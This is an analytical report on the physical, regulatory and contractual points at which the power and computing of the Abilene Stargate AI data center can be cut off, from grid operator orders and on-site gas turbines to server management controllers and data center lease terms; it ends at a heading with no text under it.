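Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) confirms that the turbines will eventually serve as backup, but so far the gas plant has also helped power the campus. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* described the supply as a mix of on-site gas and grid power. This mix makes sense because the buildings went up faster than the substation. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, dates the gas plant's completion to January 2026, two months before the larger substation reached full power.

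The two substations together now match the campus's 1.2 gigawatts, so the turbines can move to a backup role. But *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*, an investigation by the environmental news organization Floodlight, found that the turbines' permits allow continuous use, and its thermal images showed a turbine running in late March.

Floodlight also counted 62 backup diesel generators in the permits. Their purpose is unclear, because Crusoe presented the turbines as a replacement for diesel backup. They may protect the first buildings, or equipment outside the data halls. The state's permit file lists units of 2 and 3 megawatts. If the rest are similar, all 62 would add between 124 and 186 megawatts, and the turbines and diesels together would still cover less than half of the campus. One decision to cut the grid connection can therefore still stop most of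 the computing.

Crusoe appears to run the plant day to day, although the campus's master association holds the operating permit. Crusoe's job advertisement *Operations & Maintenance Technician I* offers a full-time post at Abilene in the company's power infrastructure department. Another Crusoe advertisement, *Control Room Operator*, which may be for another site, is for someone to coordinate a shift at a power plant, from cold starts to emergencies. If such an operator shut down the turbines, the computers would keep running as long as the grid could carry the campus, but during a grid outage every building relying on the turbines would stop.

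Microsoft's buildings next door will have the opposite arrangement. Crusoe (2026) plans to power them entirely from on-site generation and batteries, so the plant's operator could shut them down but a utility couldn't. An interruption in the gas supply would also shut them down once any other fuel ran out.

Crusoe has applied to build another 41 turbines and 18 generators, according to Floodlight. The state's summary doesn't name the buildings that would use the power, but the new equipment is probably for Microsoft. If some of it served OpenAI's buildings instead, the 30 percent figure would be too low.

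### Switchgear and cooling

Inside a building, switchgear divides the incoming power among the data halls. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a bank of batteries, provides power after one source fails until another starts. Power supplies in each rack then convert the current for the servers, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to less than one volt. Loss figures from Mughees and colleagues imply that 15 to 23 percent of the energy turns into heat during these steps, before it reaches the processors.

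Anyone who can open the main switchgear can stop a hall or a whole building. If the switch is upstream of the UPS, the batteries keep the servers on for a few minutes, which gives software time to save its work. Opening a switch between the UPS and the racks cuts power to the servers at once.

Shutting off the cooling also stops the computers, but more slowly than cutting the power. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and at Abilene a closed loop of liquid carries it to chillers that release it into the outside air. If the pumps stop, the chips heat up quickly, slow down and then shut off to avoid damage, even though the building still has power.

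During the Abilene campus's first winter, bad weather disrupted the liquid cooling equipment and took several buildings offline for days, Tom's Hardware reports. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reporting by The Information that also attributed the outage to power equipment, and describes more than one stoppage. "Several" is probably too many, since Epoch AI estimates that only two buildings were running that winter. The outage stopped much or all of the campus's computing for days, even though Oracle still had the chips and OpenAI still had the models. It also damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, according to TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*.

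Crusoe runs the buildings, but Oracle keeps its own staff on site. Oracle's *Sr. Critical Facility Manager*, an advertisement for a post at Abilene, describes infrastructure that third parties operate and a manager who acts as Oracle's "operational authority on site", but who must hold vendors accountable "without direct authority". So if a chiller fails, Oracle's manager can press Crusoe's staff to fix it and coordinate the response, but may not be able to give them orders.

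Another Oracle job advertisement for Abilene suggests a more direct role. It seeks someone to manage technicians and lead operations across switchgear, UPS units, generators and cooling plant at several sites. At Red Oak, another Texas site, Oracle owns the liquid cooling and electrical equipment inside data halls that it leases. Responsibility at Abilene may also be split within the building, with Crusoe operating the central plant and Oracle operating some of the equipment nearest the racks. However, job advertisements reuse a lot of standard text, and only the lease or the operating agreement would show exactly which equipment each company operates.

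Restarting a building takes longer than stopping it because the order matters. The switchgear and cooling have to work before the servers can take a full load, and the network and storage have to work before a large job can start. Mortenson describes writing detailed procedures and coordinating several organizations each time a new section of Abilene's electrical system came on. After an outage of hundreds of megawatts, the grid operator may also want the load to return gradually.

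### Racks and servers

Oracle's technicians normally work on the racks at Abilene. When Oracle began staffing the site, it advertised at least 35 technician openings and three site lead posts, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle hiring for Abilene, Texas, Stargate data center roles*. Each rack holds 72 chips, so a building with 50,000 chips has about 700 racks, and a technician who turns one off for repair shuts down about a seven-hundredth of the building's chips.

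The effect on a training job can be far larger. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results and wait for one another at each step. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 chips, and a job of that size at Abilene would span about 222 racks. If one rack shut down, the other 221 could stall until software moved the lost work to spare machines or restarted the job on the remaining racks. Losing a rack disrupts a finished model's service to customers less, because many copies of the model usually run independently and only the copies on that rack are lost.

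Data center servers normally contain a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that stays on when the main machine is off. An administrator with the right login can use it to switch the server off, switch it back on or restart it remotely. Shutting a server down this way is the easiest of the physical stops to reverse, provided the building still has power and cooling.

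As the company that runs the servers, Oracle would normally hold these logins. It might share some of them with OpenAI, since large cloud customers sometimes rent whole machines and want to restart them without asking. The two companies haven't disclosed their arrangement. Oracle's contract with a customer determines whether it may use the logins to suspend that customer's service.

An administrator can also slow the computers without stopping them by limiting the power each chip draws. Operators can use such limits to run more servers under a temporary power cap, for example when a generator is out of service.

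### The scheduler and the job

A scheduler controls the work that computers do, whereas switches and breakers act on the equipment itself. At Abilene, Oracle probably schedules the machines and OpenAI probably schedules the jobs that run on them. To take a machine out of use, Oracle can block new work and then either wait for the current job to finish or end it, without knowing what the job is. OpenAI can stop one experiment and leave another running on the racks beside it.

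To end a training run, an OpenAI engineer cancels it in the scheduler, which signals every machine involved to quit. This usually takes seconds. The run loses any progress since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. To resume the run, the scheduler finds enough free machines and loads that copy. If the checkpoint is also stored elsewhere, the run can resume at another site with enough suitable chips.

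To stop serving a model at Abilene, the lab can shut down the copies there and send customers' requests to another data center. If it has no spare capacity elsewhere, customers notice immediately, because a chatbot request can't wait until the next day as a training run can.

Canceling a job leaves the chips on and ready for another one straight away. But when training pauses, a facility's power draw can fall from near its maximum towards the idle level within seconds, as Mughees and colleagues explain. If one job were using the entire Abilene campus, ending it could cut demand by 900 megawatts or more, almost as much as opening the main breaker would.

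OpenAI can control its jobs quickly, but that doesn't let it keep the site running. A scheduler can start work only on machines that have power, cooling and a network, and OpenAI depends on other companies for all three. It has no known role in operating the substation, the turbines or the chillers. During the winter outage, it could have moved some work to other data centers, but Crusoe was responsible for repairing the cooling equipment.

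### Network links and building access

The internal network that joins the chips is separate from the links to the outside. If an administrator shuts off a section of it, the chips there stay on, but any training job that depends on them stalls within seconds. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that represented Crusoe, describes each Abilene building as having a single integrated network for up to 50,000 chips. Oracle operates the servers, so it would normally run this network.

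External fiber links connect the campus to OpenAI's engineers, its customers and its other data centers. Losing all of them would immediately stop Abilene from serving the chatbot. A training run might continue for hours if its data were already on site, but OpenAI couldn't monitor or cancel it remotely. Cruzes treats these optical links as points of control in their own right, partly because they determine whether one site can take over from another. Large sites normally have several routes from different carriers, so no single carrier can cut them off. The names of Abilene's carriers aren't public. Service usually resumes within minutes of a link being restored because the servers never lost power.

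Locking technicians out of the buildings is a much slower way to stop the computers, which can run for days or weeks without anyone touching them. Over time, failed parts accumulate, and a short stoppage can become a long one if the fault needs someone on site to fix it.

Oracle's early hiring for Abilene included a physical security manager, which suggests Oracle controls entry to at least the data halls. Crusoe's staff need to reach the power and cooling equipment, and Lancium may have its own gate or road on the wider site. A landlord's right to enter space it has leased out depends on the lease. OpenAI probably needs the least access, because its engineers can do nearly all their work remotely.

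## When may a utility or grid operator cut the power?

AEP Texas could disconnect the Abilene campus in under a second, but it needs a lawful reason. The most important one is a grid emergency. When Texas runs short of electricity, ERCOT can order utilities to cut customers off, and no public information suggests that the campus is exempt. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, adds duties for large users, but several probably don't apply to the eight existing buildings.

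A campus may also use less power because someone is being paid to reduce its demand, or lose its supply because someone hasn't paid a bill.

| Reason for the cut | Who decides | Notice | Payment to the customer | Existing Abilene buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency load shedding | ERCOT, then AEP Texas | No guaranteed minimum | None | Covered |
| Order to use backup power or cut demand | ERCOT, then AEP Texas | "Reasonable" | None in the statute | Probably exempt |
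| Emergency shutdown of a site that shares an existing power plant's connection | ERCOT | 30 minutes to shut down | None | Probably exempt |
| Paid demand reduction under Senate Bill 6 | The customer, by signing up | At least 24 hours | Yes | Only by choice |
| Unpaid bill | Electricity seller, through AEP Texas | Depends on state rules and the contract | None | Covered |

### Who supplies Abilene

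In most of Texas, the company that owns the wires doesn't sell the electricity. AEP Texas delivers power to Abilene, and a separate retail provider would normally sell it and send the bill. Compute Law Blog, an anonymous site, says AI data centers buy power this way, like any other large customer. Nobody has published the name of Abilene's provider or of the company that holds the account.

Lancium probably holds the grid connection. S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025) reports that Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, told a 2025 conference that the company can submit connection requests itself in Texas. In a March 2025 filing, *765 kV* (2025), Lancium told the state's electricity regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, that the campus's full 1,200 megawatts were "fully approved by AEP and ERCOT". Senate Bill 6 took effect three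 months later.

### ERCOT could already order emergency cuts

ERCOT's authority to order emergency cuts is older than Senate Bill 6. A state rule, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch*, directs ERCOT to order "non-discriminatory" load shedding in an emergency, so in principle an AI campus has no special protection. Load shedding means disconnecting some customers so that the whole grid doesn't collapse. ERCOT orders it only as a last resort, according to Gexa Energy, a Texas electricity retailer. ERCOT tells each utility how much demand to remove, and the utility decides which lines to disconnect.

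Utilities have usually rotated these outages among the lines that serve neighborhoods. During the winter storm of February 2021, millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died, while some industrial sites kept power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) is meant to make large users share the outages. It requires a utility to have a protocol for cutting load that it serves at transmission voltage, and to install any necessary equipment before it connects the customer. The utility must also confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", but the statute guarantees no minimum notice.

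Very large users complicate load shedding. ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2025) gives the example of a utility with 200 megawatts of demand that gains a customer that needs another 800. Suppose ERCOT ordered the utility to shed 10 percent of its usual load, or 100 megawatts. If the big customer had already shut down, the whole cut would fall on the other customers, and half of them would lose power. ERCOT therefore wants to know in advance which large users will switch off early.

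### Does Senate Bill 6 cover the existing campus?

Senate Bill 6's connection standards apply to customers that request a new or expanded connection if the site's total load would exceed 75 megawatts, although the commission may lower that threshold. The law's load-shedding duty has no size threshold, but it covers only load connected after 31 December 2025 and exempts critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

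The connection standards probably don't apply to Abilene's original 1,200 megawatts, because AEP and ERCOT approved that load before the law existed. But the standards do apply to a customer that asks for an expanded connection, and McNamara has described growing the campus to 6 gigawatts. The statute doesn't make clear whether an expansion would also bring the original load under the standards.

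It is harder to tell whether the load-shedding duty applies. Buildings 1 and 2 were running by the end of 2025 and are very likely exempt. The larger substation, which provides most of the campus's grid capacity, reached full power only in March 2026. The duty may cover most of the other six buildings if a load counts as connected when it starts drawing power, but it may cover none of them if the date of approval or of the first connection counts. Pillsbury, a law firm, says the duty applies only to new interconnections after the deadline, while Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* refers to loads "connected" after it. Neither wording makes clear whether the duty covers a connection that the utility approved before the deadline and brought to full power afterwards.

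Even if the campus were exempt, AEP Texas could still cut its power under ERCOT's older emergency authority. The new duty mainly ensures that the utility has a plan and the equipment to do so.

ERCOT has more leverage before a building starts up. Under its notice *M-B100825-01* (October 2025), every new request to energize a large load needs ERCOT's approval, which it gives only after checking that it has an accurate electrical model of the site and live measurements from there. Some of Abilene's later buildings may have needed this approval.

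The state can also delay an expansion without cutting the existing supply. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers waiting to connect to the grid, covering their funding, water use and owners. ERCOT postponed its first group study of large connections until the audit is complete, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026). The pause could matter a lot around Abilene, because AEP (2026) reports agreements to connect about 20 gigawatts of large users in the Abilene and Childress area alone, more than 16 times the existing campus's demand.

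### An order to use backup power

Senate Bill 6 also lets ERCOT order some large users, through their utility, to start their backup generators or reduce demand. ERCOT must first use nearly all the reserves it can buy in the market. McGinnis Lochridge's *Regulatory Considerations for Large Loads Co-Locating with Natural Gas Generation* interprets this authority as covering only new or expanded connections with enough on-site generation to meet at least half of the site's demand. The statute counts only generation that can't export to the grid.

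Abilene falls short of the 50 percent mark, even with the highest estimate for its diesel generators added to its gas plant:

(360.5 + 186) ÷ 1,200 ≈ 46 percent

The gas plant may not count at all. Lancium's filing describes it as available for "resource adequacy", meaning enough generation to meet demand, so the plant might also be able to supply the grid.

The threshold oddly exempts a new campus with backup for 49 percent of its load but not one with backup for 51 percent. But an order isn't necessarily a hardship, since a campus whose generators can carry its full load can comply by switching to them and keep every chip running.

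### Getting paid to use less

A customer can agree in advance to cut its demand. Senate Bill 6 requires ERCOT to create a service that pays users of at least 75 megawatts to do so, with at least 24 hours' notice. A participant must then keep its demand down until the emergency ends or it can safely return. ERCOT must exclude any customer that already cuts its demand in response to power prices or takes part in another reliability service.

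Lancium originally planned Abilene as a controllable load resource, which is close to the kind of flexibility this exclusion covers. In its filing, Lancium claims credit for the first such resource in ERCOT's market without a generator attached. A campus that followed that model couldn't also join the new service.

ERCOT's *PRS Report* (2024) proposed a simpler category, the "voluntary early curtailment load", for customers that register their willingness to cut demand when ERCOT tells them to. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers' *NPRR Comments* (2025) argues that state law entitles customers to firm service unless they agree otherwise, so a utility can't require them to register before connecting them. This is an interest group's reading of the law, and even if it is right, firm service doesn't protect a customer from an emergency cut.

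Texas also rewards large users that switch off when demand on the grid peaks. It has based their transmission charges on how much power they use during the grid's peak in each month from June to September. At the 2024 rate in Lancium's filing, $66.80 per kilowatt a year, a 1.2-gigawatt campus that ran at full power through all four peaks would owe about $80 million a year. Senate Bill 6 required the commission to reconsider this method.

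Pausing to avoid the charge leaves expensive chips idle. Abilene's computing equipment probably cost around $32 billion. If it lasts five years, it loses about $17.5 million in value every day, so avoiding the whole charge would cover only about four and a half idle days a year. A few well-timed pauses might be worthwhile, but nobody can be certain in advance which hours will set the peaks.

The savings from a pause may also go to another company that pays the electricity bill, while OpenAI loses the computing. Unless their contracts share the savings, OpenAI has little reason to agree.

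### Unpaid bills, minimum payments and exit fees

An electricity seller can have AEP Texas disconnect a customer that doesn't pay. Texas normally requires a written warning first, but large businesses can negotiate different terms, so their supply contracts matter more than the standard rules. If Lancium or Crusoe buys the power and resells it to Oracle, Oracle could pay its share on time and still be disconnected because the reseller hadn't paid.

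A utility may spend heavily on lines for a campus that never opens, and regulators don't want households to pay for them. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires a large new customer to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it has a right to the site, and provide security or another financial commitment. Once the customer has met its growth milestones and operated for a set period, the utility must return at least part of any security it holds, after deducting what the customer owes. The customer can also get money back if it withdraws.

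In March 2026 the Texas Public Utility Commission (PUC) proposed requiring projects to post security of $50,000 per megawatt, according to Compute Law Blog. A 1-gigawatt campus would have had to post $50 million, which is small compared with the cost of its chips. The commission adopted softer standards on 18 September. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power.

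Ohio requires longer commitments from customers. In July 2025, the state's regulator approved a special tariff for data centers served by AEP's subsidiary there. A new data center above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the power it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up. A customer that reserved 1,000 megawatts and used 400 would pay for 850. The data center must also show that it can afford these payments, and it owes an exit fee if it cancels the project.

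| | Texas under Senate Bill 6 | AEP's data center tariff in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 75 MW, unless the commission lowers it | 25 MW |
| Minimum payment | None in the statute | 85 percent of the power reserved, after the build-up |
| Financial security | Security or another accepted commitment | Proof that the customer can pay |
| Leaving early | Customer recovers security after deductions | Exit fee |

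The Ohio tariff is a take-or-pay contract with a utility. It gives the customer a strong reason to keep the campus in use, but no right to power during an emergency. A landowner or developer that signs it must keep paying even if its AI lab tenant leaves, unless the tenant has promised to cover the cost.

In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also concluded that most grid operators' rules for connecting large users were inadequate and directed the operators to write new ones, according to Utility Dive. The commission has little authority over ERCOT's market because the Texas grid is mostly separate from the rest of the country's, so Texas rules will still govern most of Abilene's relationship with the grid.

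### Does on-site generation free a campus from outside control?

On-site generation can make a campus independent of its utility, but only if the campus produces enough power and can run without the grid. Sharing a grid connection with an existing power plant can even increase ERCOT's control.

In January 2026, Crusoe applied to connect a planned data center at another Texas site, in Armstrong County. The 260-megawatt data center, developed with Google, would sit behind the meter of a 265.5-megawatt wind farm and use its power before it reached the grid. A neighboring 265-megawatt Crusoe data center already had permission to use the same connection. ERCOT wanted both data centers to shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency, cutting up to 525.5 megawatts of demand, about twice the wind farm's capacity.

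Crusoe and its partners called this double-counting. They argued that the state should cut only enough demand to replace the wind power that the data centers had taken off the grid. The commission disagreed in July 2026, reasoning that if only one data center shut down, the other could use all of the wind farm's output and leave none for the public. White & Case also report that ERCOT must give 60 minutes' advance notice "when practicable", and that the conditions bind future owners. Crusoe had already transferred the planned data center to a project company, Ensign Infrastructure, but the shutdown duty stayed with the site.

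The provision behind that order covers generators that ERCOT had registered as stand-alone plants by 1 September 2025. Abilene's gas plant was still under construction then, and its developers built it to serve the campus, so the 30-minute rule probably doesn't apply to it.

A campus with no grid connection would avoid ERCOT's orders, but it would need a constant supply of fuel. At a typical efficiency for gas turbines, Abilene's plant would burn roughly 80 million cubic feet of gas a day at full power. An ordinary site can't store much of that, so a pipeline company or gas supplier could shut down the plant by stopping deliveries. Public documents don't show whether Abilene has a firm gas contract or what priority it would have if supplies ran short.

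Gas and grid power can also fail together, so a gas plant is weaker protection against a Texas winter emergency than its capacity suggests. During the 2021 storm, wells and pipelines froze just as heating demand rose, and utilities worsened the shortage by cutting power to gas equipment. This helps explain why Senate Bill 6 exempts critical gas facilities from its load-shedding duty.

If trucks could keep delivering fuel, the five turbines that may burn diesel could run together for a little over eight days before each reached the requested limit of 200 hours a year. After that, the air permit would not allow them to keep running, even if there were diesel left.

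An emergency order from ERCOT wouldn't override that limit. Under Senate Bill 6, an order to use backup power does not authorize a breach of emissions limits or other environmental rules. Replacing the grid entirely at Abilene would take at least another 840 megawatts of generation, plus spare capacity for breakdowns, and gas turbines on that scale would need new air permits. A campus that leaves the grid no longer answers to ERCOT but depends more on gas suppliers and environmental regulators.

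### Who receives the order, and who bears the loss?

ERCOT would send an emergency instruction to AEP Texas, not to Oracle or OpenAI. AEP Texas could open its own breakers or tell its customer to reduce demand. For orders to use backup power, Senate Bill 6 says the customer includes the company that requested the connection and any successor. At Abilene this is probably Lancium, unless another company has taken over the connection.

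Only OpenAI can save a training run before the power goes off. A warning would have to reach it through Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle, or through a direct channel the companies have agreed on. The first priority listed in Lancium (2025) is to run Oracle's AI workloads flexibly while staying within ERCOT's operating limits. This suggests that Lancium planned to coordinate with Oracle, but the companies haven't published a procedure.

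If AEP Texas asked for a partial cut, the companies would have some choice in how to meet it. Suppose the utility wanted the campus to draw 300 megawatts less from the grid while the gas plant was idle. Crusoe could start the turbines to replace that power, and the chips could keep running. If the turbines were already at full power, the companies would have to slow the chips or shut down about two buildings.

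Facilities in Texas also disconnect without being ordered to, as they have in Northern Virginia. Mughees and colleagues report that ERCOT identified 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which cryptocurrency facilities dropped more than 100 megawatts after voltage disturbances.

Senate Bill 6 provides no compensation for emergency cuts, and utilities' standard terms usually limit their liability for outages. In the Armstrong County case, Crusoe argued that 30-minute shutdowns could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated these risks as a commercial trade-off the companies had accepted in return for a faster connection.

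The companies at the campus therefore bear the first loss, and their contracts determine how they divide it. OpenAI loses computing capacity, Oracle may lose revenue, and the lease determines whether Oracle still owes rent while the buildings are without power. Lancium, which probably has to answer to AEP Texas, might lose very little.

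## What can a landlord and a tenant do to each other under the lease?

A data center landlord can demand unpaid rent almost immediately. Before it can shut down the tenant's machines, however, it normally has to give notice of a default, allow time to fix it, end the lease and, if the tenant won't leave, go to court. If the landlord fails to supply power, the tenant can collect rent credits, leave or sue, but none of these restores power quickly.

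Site owners sometimes act before a legal dispute is resolved. In Rockdale, Texas, a company that hosted a bitcoin miner's machines cut off their power twice during a dispute. The hosting company's parent later agreed to a $185 million deal to end it.

Oracle's lease at Abilene is secret, so the best guide is a lease that another landlord had to publish. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, contains a lease that the developer signed with CoreWeave on 28 August 2025 for Building 4 at a campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. The roles are similar to those at Abilene. The landlord maintains the power and cooling equipment, and the tenant installs servers and sells their use. The building has six data halls with 25 megawatts each for the tenant's equipment, or 150 megawatts in total, about 50% more than one Abilene building.

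Applied Digital blacked out the lease's rent, most of its deadlines and several whole clauses, and left out the schedules. The remaining text still shows what the landlord and the tenant may each do.

| Subject | What the landlord may do | Stop the machines, or claim money? |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | Nothing, and it owes the tenant credits | Neither, but no machines run until it delivers |
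| Electricity | Bill the tenant for the power it uses | Money |
| Permitted use | Object if the tenant runs something other than a data center | Stop, but only by way of default and termination |
| Entry | Run the guards and keycards, and maintain the plant | Neither, though its staff can reach the switches |
| Fire or similar damage | End the lease if repairs would take over 180 days | Stop, with at least 60 days for the tenant to leave |
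| Default | Sue, and end the lease | Both, after notice and time to fix the problem |
| Tenant's equipment | Remove what the tenant leaves behind | Money, since it can't hold the chips as security |

### Delivery and power

A landlord has the most control before it hands over a data hall, because the tenant has nowhere else to install its chips. At Ellendale, rent for each hall starts only when the landlord has met a list of conditions, and an outside firm tests the equipment. If a hall is late, CoreWeave, the tenant, gets no compensation during a grace period, then a credit against future rent for each further day of delay.

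If the delay runs past a final deadline, the landlord must produce a new schedule, and CoreWeave may end the lease. If CoreWeave stays and the landlord misses the new date, CoreWeave may again end the lease. According to an Applied Digital filing reproduced by Equibles, CoreWeave owes no termination fee when it leaves an Ellendale lease for this reason. But credits and the right to leave are its only remedies for late delivery of Building 4, so it can't sue for business lost during the delay.

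Once a hall opens, CoreWeave pays rent based on the power it has reserved, and the landlord bills the electricity separately at cost. CoreWeave can switch off its machines whenever it likes, but it still owes the full rent. It may also end the lease early for any reason if it pays all the rent due for the rest of the term.

Two clauses limit the landlord's control over the electricity. The landlord promises not to do anything that would reduce the power or water it has to supply, unless CoreWeave consents. If the utility agrees, CoreWeave may also take over the landlord's contract with the utility or sign its own. Either step would protect CoreWeave from being cut off because the landlord hadn't paid its bills.

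Taking over the utility contract would give CoreWeave contractual control of the electricity supply but leave much of the physical control with the landlord. The landlord, Applied Digital's company, has to maintain the battery backup, the liquid cooling and the units that distribute power to the racks.

### What the tenant may run, and who may enter

The lease allows CoreWeave to install and operate computer equipment and to use the building for general data center purposes. It doesn't restrict which AI models run there. CoreWeave must obey the law and avoid damaging the building, so the landlord would have grounds to object to a particular model only if running it was illegal or harmed the property.

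The landlord also can't choose which AI lab uses the halls. CoreWeave may let customers install their own equipment there without asking the landlord. Most subleases do need the landlord's consent, but the landlord can't unreasonably withhold it. The landlord writes the house rules and may change them in good faith, but a new rule can't interfere with the use the lease permits. Breaking a house rule counts as a default only if the rule is one of seven that the lease labels critical to operations.

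CoreWeave's lease limits who can become its landlord. During the term, none of CoreWeave's competitors may acquire control of the landlord. Most other buyers must have enough money and either experience running such a building or an operator that has it. The landlord also may not name the building after a competitor. A similar clause at Abilene could let Oracle block a sale of the buildings it leases to a rival cloud company, such as Microsoft, which is next door.

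CoreWeave has access to its halls at all hours, but its landlord, Applied Digital, runs the guards, keycards and cameras. Applied Digital blacked out the clause on the landlord's right to enter. Its staff must be able to reach at least some of the equipment near the racks, since they maintain it.

Some tenants would rather have a different company operate the building. Bishop and Kuschel advise them to negotiate the right to replace the operator before they sign, in case maintenance goes badly or a less experienced landlord takes over. A landlord that earns fees from operating the building may resist. If Oracle has such a right at Abilene, it could have considered replacing Crusoe after the winter outage without moving its servers.

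### When the building fails

The lease requires the landlord to provide certain essential services. CoreWeave's remedies for interruptions are in a schedule that Applied Digital left out of the filing. According to Bishop and Kuschel, tenants usually ask for compensation, a right to leave and a right of self-help, which lets the tenant fix the problem itself. Self-help is probably the most useful of the three for a tenant with stalled chips, because it is the only one that might restart them. The CoreWeave lease has a self-help clause, but the filing shows only the clause's title.

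The rules on fire and other disasters are public. CoreWeave may leave if repairs take more than 180 days and the damage either prevents normal use of the building or cuts the available power below 90 percent of what CoreWeave reserved (22.5 megawatts for a 25-megawatt hall). In the meantime, rent falls in proportion to the space that CoreWeave can't use and doesn't use.

The landlord may also end the lease if it reasonably estimates that repairs will take more than 180 days. The tenant doesn't have to be at fault, and the lease doesn't limit this right to the damaged halls. Under a literal reading, a serious fire in one hall could let the landlord end the lease on all six and give CoreWeave 60 days to move out. Bishop and Kuschel suggest that data center tenants negotiate a right to rebuild, even if they have to pay part of the cost, because powered buildings are hard to replace.

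Under the lease, neither CoreWeave nor its landlord can recover lost profits or other indirect losses from the other, and each side's total liability is capped, with exceptions. So if a cooling failure stopped an AI service for a week, CoreWeave might get a rent credit but couldn't claim the revenue it would have earned.

Rent is due without deductions unless the lease specifically allows one, so a tenant that withholds rent over a bad outage may put itself in default. The lease also excuses a landlord's failure to perform if it is caused by force majeure, an event outside the landlord's control. Whether that includes a grid operator's emergency order depends on a definition that Applied Digital blacked out.

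### Default and termination

If CoreWeave misses a payment, the landlord must send written notice and wait several business days before declaring a default. CoreWeave gets longer to fix other breaches. If it can't fix one within the normal period, it avoids default by starting promptly and continuing until the breach is fixed. Insolvency isn't on the list of defaults, so financial trouble alone wouldn't let the landlord end the lease while CoreWeave kept paying rent.

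Under CoreWeave's lease, the landlord may respond to a default with any remedy the law provides, including terminating the lease and claiming damages. Bishop and Kuschel describe a landlord's right to terminate, even after a default, as a major point of negotiation in data center leases.

The published text of the lease gives the landlord no right to suspend power to collect a debt. The redacted parts might contain a narrower right, such as one to act when a tenant draws more power than it reserved. The landlord would apparently have to end the lease before it could stop CoreWeave's machines over unpaid rent. If CoreWeave then stayed, the landlord could charge rent at a special rate and evict it through the courts.

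CoreWeave has matching rights against the landlord. If the landlord breaks a promise and doesn't fix the problem in time, CoreWeave can sue or give notice that it is leaving. If the landlord fixes the problem before the notice expires, the lease continues. Leaving would hurt CoreWeave more than the landlord, though, because CoreWeave would need another building with enough power and liquid cooling.

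### Who keeps the chips

At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost per megawatt, a 150-megawatt site would hold about $4.2 billion of computing equipment. A landlord owed rent would want to keep that equipment as security, and the law in some states gives landlords a lien, a claim on a tenant's property until the tenant pays.

CoreWeave's landlord gave up any such lien, so it can't lock the doors and keep the chips until CoreWeave pays. It can still sue for the rent and, if it wins, pursue CoreWeave's property like any other creditor with a court judgment.

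When the lease ends, CoreWeave must remove its equipment by a deadline. If it doesn't, the landlord may remove the equipment and bill CoreWeave for the work. If equipment is still there after an early termination, the landlord can also give CoreWeave 30 days' notice to collect it, then treat anything left as abandoned and dispose of it. The machines would already have stopped by then, so this clause mainly affects who ends up with the chips.

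### Quiet enjoyment

Quiet enjoyment is a landlord's promise that neither it nor anyone whose rights come from it will interfere with the tenant's use of the space. CoreWeave's lease contains this promise, and most leases have something like it.

If the landlord locked CoreWeave out, or switched off a hall to speed up a payment, while the lease was still in force, CoreWeave could claim a breach of the promise of quiet enjoyment. It could also ask a court for an injunction, an order to restore access or power. But the promise doesn't stop the landlord from using rights that the lease gives it, so it may give a tenant little protection if the lease includes a broad right to suspend service.

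The promise also doesn't bind parties whose rights rank above the landlord's, and Building 4 has two. CoreWeave's immediate landlord is a project company that rents the land from another Applied Digital company, under a ground lease signed two days before the CoreWeave deal. Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation also held a mortgage. If the project company defaulted, CoreWeave could lose the building to either the ground landlord or the bank.

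### How a non-disturbance agreement works

CoreWeave dealt with this risk by requiring a "subordination, non-disturbance and attornment agreement" from each party above its landlord. In such an agreement, the tenant agrees to rank below the lender or ground landlord (subordination). In return, that party promises to leave the tenant in place as long as the tenant doesn't default (non-disturbance). The tenant also promises to accept whoever takes over the property as its new landlord (attornment).

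The ground landlord had to sign when the main lease was signed. The bank could sign later, but if it didn't, CoreWeave could end the lease unless the landlord repaid the loan or freed the property from the mortgage.

The same agreement can protect a subtenant. TeraWulf's *Form 10-K* describes a campus at Abernathy, Texas, where the data center company Aligned owns about 120 acres and rents part of the site to a second company. That company subleases a data center to Fluidstack, which provides AI computing. If the company in the middle stopped paying Aligned, a non-disturbance agreement would work like this:

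1. Aligned gives notice of the default, and the middle company fails to pay.
2. Aligned ends the ground lease. Normally Fluidstack's sublease would fall with it, because the middle company can't rent out space that it no longer has.
3. Aligned instead accepts Fluidstack as its direct tenant, on terms close to those of the sublease.
4. Fluidstack pays its rent to Aligned, and its machines stay where they are.

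Some chains of leases are longer. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) lists Somerset Operating Company as the owner of 621 acres at the Lake Mariner campus in New York, and a TeraWulf company as its tenant. Another TeraWulf subsidiary leases buildings there to Fluidstack, and Google may take over those leases if Fluidstack stops paying, according to TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025).

A non-disturbance agreement preserves the tenant's right to stay, but it doesn't ensure that anyone keeps the building running. If the failed company employed the people who looked after the chillers, someone would have to keep paying them or find replacements, and the machines might stop even though nobody had evicted the tenant.

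Abilene has the same kind of chain, so Oracle would want a promise from Lancium and from every lender with a mortgage on the buildings. Any such agreements are private, but Oracle very likely insisted on them. Bishop and Kuschel report that landlords and lenders usually accept these agreements in principle and negotiate the details.

### The power cuts at Rockdale

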